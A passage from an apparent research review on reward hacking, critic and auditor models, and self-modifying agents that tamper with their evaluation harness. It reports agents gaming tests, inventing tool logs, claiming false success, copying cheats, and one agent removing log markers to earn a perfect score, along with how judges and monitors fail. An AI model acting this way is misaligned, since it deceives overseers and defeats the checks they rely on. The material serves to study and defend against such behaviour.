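The exponent γ sets how sharply a low Auditor score reduces the reward. Among high-scoring responses, the reward model gave genuine ones an average of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, so its scores barely separated them. The Auditor gave them averages of 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, a typical genuine response gets 0.91 × 0.89², or 0.72, and a typical exploit gets 0.89 × 0.21², or 0.04. The formula needs positive rewards, because multiplying a negative reward by a small number would shrink the penalty for an exploit.

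The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The third column comes from retraining the reward model on the Hacker's exploits without using an Auditor.

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary reward | Retrained reward model | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave in to users who disputed correct answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length of response, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
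| Gamed the tests in programming tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Solved programming tasks on hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Retraining on the Hacker's exploits alone cut test gaming from 56.9% to 32.3%. Adding the Auditor cut it further to 18.4% without reducing the number of problems solved. The agent still gamed the tests almost five times as often as it did before training.

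Unlike in RLAC, nothing checks the Auditor's individual verdicts, so the agent loses reward if the Auditor wrongly distrusts an honest response. Beigi and colleagues report that the Auditor misjudged 4–7% of genuine responses and 5–9% of exploits. A detector with error rates this low would rank at least 85% of pairs correctly, which is above the 82% ranking figure, so the two results can't describe the same set of responses. The higher error rate implied by the ranking figure may be closer to what a developer would see.

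An Auditor also needs training on the kind of cheating it has to catch. Auditors trained on flattery or padded answers ranked genuine code above exploits only 58% and 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, so a repair agent would need an Auditor trained on code. The Hacker's cheating carried over to other tasks more easily than the Auditor's ability to detect it. After training only to game code, a Hacker gave in to users 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%.

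### Why honest work leaves the critic idle

The deterrence condition assumes a fixed detection rate. If the critic is also learning from rewards, its detection rate depends on whether looking for faults increases its reward. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* using the inspection game, an older model from economics in which one player decides whether to cheat and an inspector decides whether to check.

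Suppose a share p of the agent's work is sound. A critic that inspects a piece of work earns B if it catches a failure, loses F if it raises a false alarm, and pays a cost k for looking. On average, inspecting earns

(1 − p)B − pF − k.

If a critic earns reward only for catches, with B = 1, F = 0 and k = 0.1, inspecting earns 0.4 on average when half the work is sound and nothing when 90% is sound. Above 90%, inspecting loses reward on average, so training teaches the critic to stop. Even if k were 0, the average reward for inspecting would shrink to zero as the agent became honest.

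The agent then has less reason to stay honest. Suppose cheating adds 0.5 to its reward, perhaps because an easier answer looks just as good, and getting caught subtracts 2. Cheating raises its expected reward whenever the critic inspects less than a quarter of the work. Below that level, the agent starts cheating again, which makes inspection worthwhile again.

In the only equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the critic gains by changing its own behaviour, 90% of the work is sound and the critic inspects 25% of the work. Doubling the agent's penalty for getting caught halves the inspection rate to 12.5% but leaves the share of sound work at 90%. Doubling the critic's reward for a catch raises that share to 95%. In this model, a heavier penalty on the agent therefore reduces inspections without making the agent more honest, a result known as the paradox of penalties.

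The paradox applies only if both models settle at this balance, and learning models may cycle instead. People don't quite follow the theory either. In the laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, higher punishments reduced inspection, but offenders responded to them more than the theory predicts.

### What each outcome pays

Agarwal and colleagues tested these ideas with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one acting as the agent and the other as the critic. The agent either wrote a program or abstained. The critic either wrote a single test designed to make a faulty program fail or abstained. The researchers then ran the program against trusted tests to check whether it worked.

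The researchers keep the value of an outcome to the developers separate from the rewards that train the models, and the table shows both. The default rewards are their starting point. The "audit-seeking" rewards encourage the critic to test more, and the binary rewards are a simple baseline.

| Outcome | Value to developers | Agent's default reward | Critic: default | Critic: audit-seeking | Critic: binary |
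|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work, critic declines to test | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct work, critic's test passes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Caught failure | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Silent failure, critic declines to test | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Silent failure, critic's test misses it | −1.0 | 0.1 | −0.15 | −0.65 | 0 |
| False alarm | −0.3 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.55 | 0 |
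| Agent abstains | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | – | – |

A silent failure is a false success that nobody notices, so the developers consider it the worst outcome. They would rather an agent abstain than fail, unless the critic catches the failure.

The default rewards give the critic an incentive not to test, because declining is never penalised, while a test that misses a fault loses 0.15 and a false alarm loses 1. Suppose the critic's tests expose 40% of faulty programs and wrongly fail 10% of correct ones. Under the default rewards, testing then has a higher expected reward than declining only if at least 33% of programs are faulty. Under the audit-seeking rewards, the threshold is about 10%, because they reward catches more, penalise false alarms less, and penalise the critic for declining to test a faulty program.

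The critic almost entirely stopped testing when the researchers kept the default rewards throughout training. As the agent improved, the critic wrote fewer tests, and by round 46 of 80 it declined to test 99.7% of the time. When the critic didn't test, a wrong program earned the agent 0.1, the same as abstaining, so the agent had no reason to admit that it couldn't solve a problem. At the end of training, 59.8% of its answers on held-out problems were wrong programs, almost the same as the 61.9% at the start.

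The binary rewards avoided this collapse. The critic earns 1 for a test that a correct program passes and nothing for declining, so it has a reason to test even when all the work is sound. But when most work is sound, it can collect that reward with trivial tests, such as checking February 2023 every time. The rewards also don't penalise the agent for submitting a wrong program, and 60.8% of its answers were still wrong programs even though the critic stayed active. An active critic changes the agent's behaviour only if the agent loses reward when it is caught.

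### Changing the rewards during training

The researchers mainly respond by repeatedly adjusting the rewards. A controller chooses from eight sets of rewards, including the default and audit-seeking sets. Others encourage the agent to abstain, or penalise silent failures more heavily. After each choice, the agent trains for 75 steps and then the critic does. The controller measures the average value to the developers on held-out problems, then chooses again. It favours sets that have recently worked well, but keeps trying those whose results are still uncertain.

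With this controller, the share of answers that were wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. Training the agent alone for the same total number of steps left the share at 62.2%. No single set of rewards explains the improvement, because the controller's final estimates for all eight sets were nearly equal. The default set ranked third, even though it failed badly when used alone.

Much of the improvement came from abstaining, which would be worthless if the agent had abstained at random. To test this, the researchers blocked the agent from abstaining. Its answers were wrong on 86% of the problems it would have declined and on 58% of all problems, so it was mostly declining problems it couldn't solve. By contrast, when they trained an agent without a critic and gave it a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, it abstained on 97.5% of problems.

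The agent was too cautious on new material. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, it submitted wrong programs 56.8% of the time, compared with 84.0% under the binary rewards. But it also solved fewer problems, and it scored lower than the untrained model on the developers' own scale. Each method had only one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

The experiment had trusted tests that revealed every fault the critic missed. Most real work has no such tests, so developers can't penalise silent failures they don't know about. For such cases, Agarwal and colleagues propose random review, in which an expensive judge, such as a person, examines everything the critic flags and a random share of the rest. Neither model can predict which unflagged work will go to the judge.

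If the judge reviews 5% of unflagged work and the penalty for each exposed miss is 4, the critic loses an average of 0.2 for each fault it ignores. This matches the audit-seeking rewards, but the developers don't need to know about every failure. To estimate how much work is faulty, they must count each randomly reviewed item 20 times, since it stands for 19 others that nobody examined. This makes the estimate noisy when reviews are rare. The researchers worked out the proposal mathematically but didn't use it in their experiment.

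If nearly all the agent's work is sound, the critic gets little practice at finding faults, even with random review and whatever its rewards are. Agarwal and colleagues compare their proposal with work by the economist David Rahman, who showed that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest. For the repair agent, developers could insert some broken repairs, such as the special line for 2024. The critic would then always have something to find, and the developers could measure its detection rate because they would know where the faults were.

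### Fixed critics and critics that learn

A frozen critic is simpler and takes less compute than one that keeps learning, but the agent can learn which errors it misses. Wu and colleagues compared the two by freezing their critic in some runs. Over three rounds of training on programs, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%. Some of that fall is expected, because an improving agent leaves fewer errors to find. But the share stayed above 39% for the critic that kept learning, even though its agent improved at least as fast. The frozen critic also began to produce minor variations of its earlier tests.

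The effect on the finished programs was small. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems, the agent trained with the learning critic scored 93.3% and the one trained with the frozen critic 92.1%, a difference of two problems.

On biographies, 82.5% of the smaller model's facts were correct with the frozen critic, compared with 81.7% with the learning critic, partly because the agent facing the frozen critic wrote less. It included 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the agent facing the learning critic included 21.6. Saying less is an easy way to satisfy a critic, much like over-hedging. A repair agent could do the same by making its reports too vague to refute, so developers should measure what an agent achieves as well as how often it is wrong.

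A learning critic starts out weak. In Wu and colleagues' work, the biographies became slightly less accurate in the early rounds because the critic objected to minor or imaginary errors. A critic can also lose the ability to recognise an old trick if the agent stops using it, and may then miss it when the agent tries it again.

A common remedy is to keep showing the critic old examples. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a critic to tell an agent's answers from human ones, using a mix of the agent's recent and older answers. It also pauses the critic's training whenever the critic gets too many answers right, because an agent that never fools the critic gets no useful signal about how to improve. Beigi and colleagues use both precautions with their Hacker and Auditor. They store 1,000 past exploits that the Auditor found hard to recognise. When they stored only 250, the final agent gamed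 its tests 25.0% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the full 1,000.

Developers also have to decide whether the agent and the critic should be the same model. *Code-A1* (2026) describes a problem with using one model to write both the programs and the tests. If the model can see its program while writing a test, it can choose a trivial one that the program will pass, but if it can't, its tests are too general to find that program's particular bugs. *Code-A1* therefore trains two separate models with opposing rewards, so the critic can read the code without being rewarded for writing easy tests. It also rewards tests for being valid as well as difficult, since even a correct program would fail an impossible test.

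The critic may not need to keep learning until the end of training. Agarwal and colleagues saved the agent and the critic at eight points during training and tested every pairing. Later versions of the agent generally did better whichever critic they faced, but critics stopped improving after about a quarter of the training. The best result paired the final agent with a critic from that early point. Beigi and colleagues freeze their Auditor even earlier, before the real agent starts training. They argue that a detector trained against a determined Hacker can withstand an agent that isn't deliberately trying to evade it. But a frozen Auditor can't adapt to an exploit that the Hacker never tried.

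## When do critics fail?

A critic can fail even when its rewards are well designed. A confident report can persuade it, it may have the same blind spots as the agent, and it may never see the evidence that would show whether a claim is true. Even when a critic catches a cheat, other agents may still copy the cheat.

### Persuasion

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a judge model scored each of a tool simulator's predictions from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The simulator learned to raise its scores by adding assurances of success, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and by repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. The paper doesn't report how often the simulator did either.

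The developers responded in three ways. For some predictions, they had a program check the answer and combined the judge's scores with the program's in a nine-to-one ratio. They also told the judge to require an exact match wherever only one answer could be right, so praise there earned nothing. Finally, they showed the judge only the marked prediction, not the simulator's reasoning. This last step can't remove praise from the prediction itself, so the first two matter more. The paper calls these remedies effective but doesn't measure them separately.

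Agents' closing messages can sway a judge in the same way. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) is the source of the 65% ceiling that Sediqin and colleagues cite for judges of false success. It examined agents handling simulated customer-service requests, using a database to check whether each agent had succeeded. Three judge models rated runs that ended in confident language as more complete than runs that ended in an admission of failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

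When one failed run claimed success and another admitted failure, the judges found the false claim more suspicious in only 18–30% of pairs. An anti-deception reward based on these judges would therefore tend to favour the false claim. In a small further test, rewriting honest admissions in a confident style changed the verdict in roughly 20–25% of cases.

But persuasion is only part of the problem. The best judge ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the agent's closing message raised this to 64%, and removing everything the agent wrote gave 61%. The judges still couldn't reliably tell from the tools' outputs whether the agent had done the job. They were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better.

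Advani also trained a simple classifier on word patterns. A person who reviewed the 10% of runs ranked most suspicious would find 72% of false successes using the classifier's ranking and 13% using the best judge's. However, half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms, and it did much worse when moved between airline and retail tasks. Confident rewording fooled the classifier about as often as it fooled the judges, so an agent trained against the classifier could probably learn to evade it.

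Empty persuasion doesn't work on every judge. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fixed persuasive reply, with no information about the task, won fewer than 1% of its comparisons. Assurances may work better when they accompany plausible work that the judge can't easily check.

### Shared blind spots

Developers often ask a model to review its own work because it is cheap and convenient. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested self-review on loopholes in regulations. They built 72 simulated systems of rules and based 32 of them on real regulations as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes. A model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and the scoring scheme, wrote strategies, and trained on the scores they earned. Nobody asked it to look for loopholes. Whenever it exploited one, the system added a rule to close it and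 training continued.

The model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that real regulators later closed. In the airline simulation, a traveller earned a point for every dollar saved. The model recommended booking a longer journey because it was cheaper, getting off at the stopover, and carrying only hand luggage so that no bag went on to the final airport.

When Liu and colleagues asked the model to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. It reliably caught those that raised explicit legal or ethical issues but missed those that relied on ambiguous procedures or how institutions interact. The rate also varied widely between subjects. The study didn't compare this self-review with a review by another model, so some of the missed loopholes may be hard for any model to recognise.

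Other defences in the simulations didn't help much either. Making the penalties in the scoring scheme 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. In longer training runs, some later strategies used the same trick but sounded more compliant with the new rules. The researchers recommend auditing outcomes and using independent reviewers, including subject experts.

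A different model is the obvious choice for an independent reviewer, but different models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judge models to pick the better of two answers, then measured how strongly their errors were correlated. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

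independent judges. The table shows the results for 400 pairs of answers.

| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
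| Frontier and small open models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges from different companies were the most accurate group, but their errors were the most strongly correlated. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For example, two judges that are each wrong on 8% of cases would both be wrong on 0.64% of cases if their errors were independent, but on about 4.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

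Choosing judges from different companies didn't noticeably reduce the correlation between their errors. Mixing frontier and small models did, because their errors had little in common. But the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than the three best judges' majority vote, because most of the added judges made many more errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared errors and choose a voting method. The same set could serve as an anchor.

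Even a unanimous verdict can be wrong, because critics can share the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Some shared errors may reflect disputed labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, but couldn't separate shared misunderstandings from disagreement among the human labelers.

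A critic tends to miss errors that it shares with the agent it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly models from the same provider or family. When the judge and the model gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it as correct. Similarly, a critic that treats every fourth year as a leap year would approve a repair that fails in 2100. A hidden test for 2100 would catch the error if the test's author knew that 2100 is not a leap year.

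### Missing evidence

Some faults don't appear in what the critic reads. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured this at a simulated support desk that handles refunds. A script produced correct runs, and a program changed one step at a time to create 300 faulty ones. In 200 of these, the reply to the customer was the same as in the correct run. For example, the agent might refund the right amount without checking that the customer was eligible.

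A 14-billion-parameter model judged the runs from only the request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on their type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because the text it read was identical. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of 100 correct runs. With so few correct runs, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

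The model's ability to tell faulty runs from correct ones depended on its instructions as well as the evidence it saw. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the difference between its flag rates on faulty and correct runs fell from 100 percentage points to 69.

A judge that checked each of the agent's steps could still miss false claims in its reply. In another 50 runs, the agent did everything correctly but added an invented promise to its reply. The step-by-step judge caught one promise, about a voucher, all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three promises only once in 42 runs. In one missed case, the agent wrote "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although the record mentioned no subscription. Asking the judge three times and taking a majority vote brought no measurable gain, because the three attempts usually missed the same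 promises.

The same problem arises when a critic checks the agent repairing the February bug. The table compares the evidence it might receive.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | What the agent claims, and whether its claims contradict each other | Whether the claims are true |
| Finished work | What the files contain, such as the special line for 2024 or an edited test | Whether the agent ran the tests, and how the program behaves in use |
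| Protected log | Which commands the agent ran and what they returned | Whether the tests covered enough cases |
| Independent rerun | Whether the program now passes the original and hidden tests | Whether the agent ran the tests itself, and whether the program fails on other inputs |

The evidence needed to check a claim depends on the claim, and even a protected log may be incomplete. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of 395 disputed claims because the records didn't establish the relevant state of the work.

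The remedy is to let the critic gather evidence instead of giving it a fixed transcript. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such critics, recommends that they reread files, query databases and repeat critical steps before giving a verdict. After the agent has finished, the judge in *AJ-Bench* (2026) enters the environment and inspects its actual state. In its instructions, the judge is warned that the description of a screen may be cut short, and told to look further rather than guess what is missing.

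An independent check might also make agents less likely to claim false successes, although the evidence is thin. In Advani's data, false successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the system too. Telecom was the only set of tasks with this check, and it had only 15 false successes, so other differences might explain the gap.

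### Rejection without deterrence

A critic can catch nearly every attempt to cheat and still not deter further attempts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six models. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the design, predictions and main analysis were recorded before each one began.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade agents from tailoring code to particular test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by adding a special case like the repair agent's line for 2024.

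In one experiment, an AI reviewer decided whether to accept each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Another agent then saw each cheat and the reviewer's verdict in a shared record, and 59 of these 172 agents (34%) also cheated. In a separate experiment, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

The reviewer and the agents used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so a critic can sometimes detect cheating by agents that share its model. These cheats broke an explicit rule, so they were probably easier to recognise than the regulatory loopholes, which complied with the rules as written.

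One of Vaid's two explanations for the copying is that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Even without examples, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

The other explanation is that agents learn how to cheat from the record, and they can learn this even from a rejected cheat. In one experiment, agents could read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had lost out. This cut copying from 96% to 68%, so most agents still cheated. Seeing honest programs fail the faulty test raised cheating from 0% to 14%, with no cheat in the record to copy.

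The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases, reported the faulty test every time and never cheated. This doesn't show that Claude models in general are resistant, because another study that Vaid cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Warnings reduced cheating, especially before a cheat had been accepted. After an honest agent used the team chat to name the faulty test and the rule against cheating, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that had been accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled work, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But a note in the record saying that an honest agent had stopped made almost no difference. A critic may therefore do more good by explaining a fault to the other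 agents than by only marking the work as rejected.

Agents can also discover and spread cheats that no experimenter planted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how researchers asked a group of Gemini agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and within 27 minutes the exploit had spread through the agents' shared library. About a quarter of the agents audited work, boycotted the library's results or complained, but Vaid notes that they had no tools to stop the spread.

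This matters for self-modifying agents because later versions often read earlier attempts. Suppose a critic rejects a version of the repair agent that added the special line for 2024, but the archive keeps its code and test results. The loop won't build on that version, but a later version can still read the line and see that the code passed both tests. In weight training, by contrast, the model learns nothing from a discarded attempt.

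How much cheating carries over to new problems may depend on how much of the earlier attempt an agent sees. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

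Vaid's agents had fixed weights and copied examples rather than learning from rewards. The experiments therefore don't show that penalties fail during training, and a model trained with a good penalty might be less likely to copy a cheat. The tasks also favoured cheating more than most, because no honest program could pass every visible test.

Vaid recommends sending warnings to the team first and accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Developers could also remove rejected cheats from the archive or replace their code with a short description of the fault. Either change would deny later versions a working example, but the experiments didn't test whether this stops the copying.

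## What happens when the agent can change its own evaluation?

An agent that can edit its own harness may be able to switch off a check instead of evading it. Training against a detector tends to lower the detection rate gradually, but a single edit can reduce it to zero.

### A perfect score without the markers

The best-documented case comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own coding agent and stores the versions in an archive. Its agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and a result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one run it wrote that six tests had passed and summarised what each one verified, although it had run nothing. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by the company that helped build the system, adds that these invented logs then became part of the agent's context.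 The agent then treated its changes as tested.

Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this fault over 150 iterations. They scored each new agent on only three tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real Python projects, because an agent that made up tool use on one task was likely to do so on the others.

Each task had a maximum score of 2. An agent earned the first point if its logs were free of invented tool use. It could then earn the second point by using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

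The scoring relied on markers that the harness wrote into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If a marker turned up in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call instead of making one. The researchers told the agent not to change the markers and hid the functions that searched for them.

Agent 96, one of two agents that stood out, scored 1.67, equivalent to full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls, then tried fixes such as deleting a call from the model's text when the harness had no record of it. Zhang and colleagues considered this a partial but legitimate solution.

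Agent 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications, but it was still inventing tool use. The second modification removed the markers and logged tool calls in a new format. The comment beside the new lines, "Use structured format instead of text markers", sounds like routine tidying. The harness still recorded real tool calls, but the hidden functions had no markers left to find.

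The edit doesn't show whether the model meant to defeat the check, but intent doesn't affect selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects parent agents roughly in proportion to their scores, with some preference for those with few descendants. Agent 114 was therefore more likely to become a parent than an agent with equally few descendants that had made real progress.

The agent never changed the checking functions. Shah and Kathrotia advise developers to keep grading scripts and logs where the agent can't write to them, but here the code that produced the evidence was part of the harness the agent was supposed to improve. Testing on three hundred tasks instead of three wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because none of the runs would have contained a marker.

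Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of hacking was more frequent when they didn't hide the checking functions, though they give no rates. Agent 114 shows that hiding them wasn't enough. The markers were still visible in the agent's code, and an instruction to leave them alone is also a hint that they matter. A hidden scorer can even attract attention. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in a July 2026 hacking incident seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their scorer worked, not by stealing answers.

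The developers caught the edit because the archive preserves every change to the code. Sakana AI says the edit was easy to detect, which is believable because it was short and produced a suspiciously perfect score. A similar edit that raised the score from 1.3 to 1.5 might not have prompted anyone to check.

### What an edit to the check is worth

The deterrence condition treats the detection rate q as fixed. If an accepted claim of success earns 1, admitting failure earns 0 and a detected false claim loses 4, then a false claim earns 1 − 5q on average. At q = 0.2 this average is zero, the same as for admitting failure. If the agent edits the check so that q falls to 0.1, the average rises to 0.5, and if it disables the check, the average rises to 1.

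A heavier penalty protects against small cuts in the detection rate, q. With a penalty of 9, lying would break even only if q fell to 0.1, but no penalty deters lying once q reaches zero.

Even an agent that never lies would score higher without the check, because the check wrongly flags some true claims. With a false-positive rate of 0.06 and a penalty of 4, a true claim earns 0.70 on average instead of 1.

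The table applies these numbers to versions of the repair agent, each scored on 100 repairs. Halving the detection rate is assumed to leave the false-positive rate unchanged.

| Version | Working repairs | Reports | State of the check | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | Honest | Intact | 42 |
| B | 60 | Always claims success | Intact | 42 |
| C | 80 | Honest | Intact | 56 |
| D | 60 | Honest | Disabled | 60 |
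| E | 60 | Always claims success | Detection rate halved | 62 |
| F | 60 | Always claims success | Disabled | 100 |

Only version C has become better at repairing programs, but a loop that keeps the highest-scoring version would select D, E or F instead. Version D shows that honesty doesn't necessarily protect the check, since all its reports are true and it still scores higher than C. This can happen without any version planning it, because the model needs to propose such an edit only once, perhaps as a simplification or a way to stop false alarms.

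### An audit of real self-improvement runs

A single case can't show how common these edits are, so Wang and colleagues audited the published records of five systems for what they call harness tampering. They treated all the edits from one iteration as a unit and checked whether any broke an obligation the harness should meet.

Each finding is classified by the job the affected code does and by the obligation the edit breaks. The code's job may be running a version, scoring it, choosing which version to keep, recording results, or passing material on to later iterations. The examples in the table apply the seven obligations to the repair agent.

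| Obligation | What should hold | How an edit could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | Count every program that runs as repaired |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | Save a success rate of 1.0 whatever the tests returned |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows the set procedure | Repeat a failed test until it passes when the rules allow one attempt |
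| Authorisation and access | The agent stays within its permitted boundaries | Read the hidden test for 2028 |
| Protected artefacts | Protected files and states keep their contents | Change the expected answer for February 2024 to 28 |
| Provenance | A result belongs to the version and run it names | Copy an older version's score into the new version's record |
| Completeness | Every required item is present | Leave failed repairs out of the average |

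Intent doesn't matter, so dropping crashed runs from an average counts as tampering even if the model only wanted to stop an error message.

To test possible auditors, Wang and colleagues needed to know in advance which edits broke an obligation. They took real changes from three of the systems and had GPT-5.6 Sol insert one to five pairs of edits into each. Both edits in a pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one broke an obligation. Because Sol wrote both, an auditor could not pick out the violations just by recognising Sol's style. People checked the quality of a subset.

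The auditors had two tasks. In the easier one, the researchers pointed to some lines and asked whether they were tampering. In the harder one, the auditors had to find the tampering in the whole change. The test sets held 1,765 and 1,801 samples. The last three columns of the table refer to the harder task.

| Auditor | Accuracy on marked lines | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Cost of the test |
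|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% | $3.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | $68.60 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
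| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |

The trained Qwen model has one of the highest detection rates, but it is nearly useless because it flags harmless edits almost as often as tampering. Among the models that can tell the two apart well, Sol detects the most tampering, though it may have had an advantage in finding edits that it wrote itself. Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the real records because it was far cheaper than the other strong auditors.

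Luna reported tampering in every system. ADAS and AFlow search for better agent designs and workflows, while *Hyperagents* also lets the agent change its improvement procedure. ScientistOne is a borderline case, since it edits research workspaces and shared settings but doesn't evolve its own harness.

| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Average findings carried by the final best agent |
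|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| *Hyperagents* | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not traceable |

The last column shows the number of findings still active in the code of each system's best agent, counted by tracing that agent back through its ancestors. AFlow and ScientistOne ran for at most 20 iterations, and some of AFlow's final agents had no findings in their histories. The two systems with long runs accumulated far more findings, including some that appeared early and survived to the end.

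An edit can persist without raising an agent's score. To learn whether tampering helped those agents win, someone would have to undo the flagged edits in a winning agent and score it again.

The type of finding also varied between systems. In *Hyperagents*, 59% of findings affected the code that scores versions. Recording accounted for 30% of findings in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and execution accounted for 42% in ADAS. These breakdowns are less reliable than the overall rates because Luna often misidentifies what is wrong with a bad edit even when it spots one. On the planted edits, it found the tampering and named the right job for the code only 40.2% of the time, and it found the tampering and named the right obligation 46.0% of the time.

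### How far to trust the rates

Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's findings on real changes, but no person confirmed every finding behind these percentages. The published rates come from Luna's judgments and are not corrected for its errors.

Those errors matter most when tampering is rare. Suppose a system makes 1,000 edits and 5% of them are tampering. With a detection rate of 74.9%, Luna catches about 37 of the 50 bad edits. With a false-positive rate of 6.3%, it also flags about 60 of the 950 harmless ones, so only about 38% of its flags are correct. That share would fall to about 11% if 1% of edits were tampering and rise to about 75% if 20% were. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when one item in a thousand is a true case, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false.

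A standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, works backwards from the share of items flagged to the true share. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out for judge models. With detection rate q, false-positive rate f and flagged share p, it gives

true share = (p − f) / (q − f).

In the example, p is 9.7%, and the formula recovers the true 5%. The same correction doesn't work for the audit. For ADAS, the formula gives (84.6 − 6.3) / (74.9 − 6.3), or 114%, but the share of iterations with tampering can't exceed 100%.

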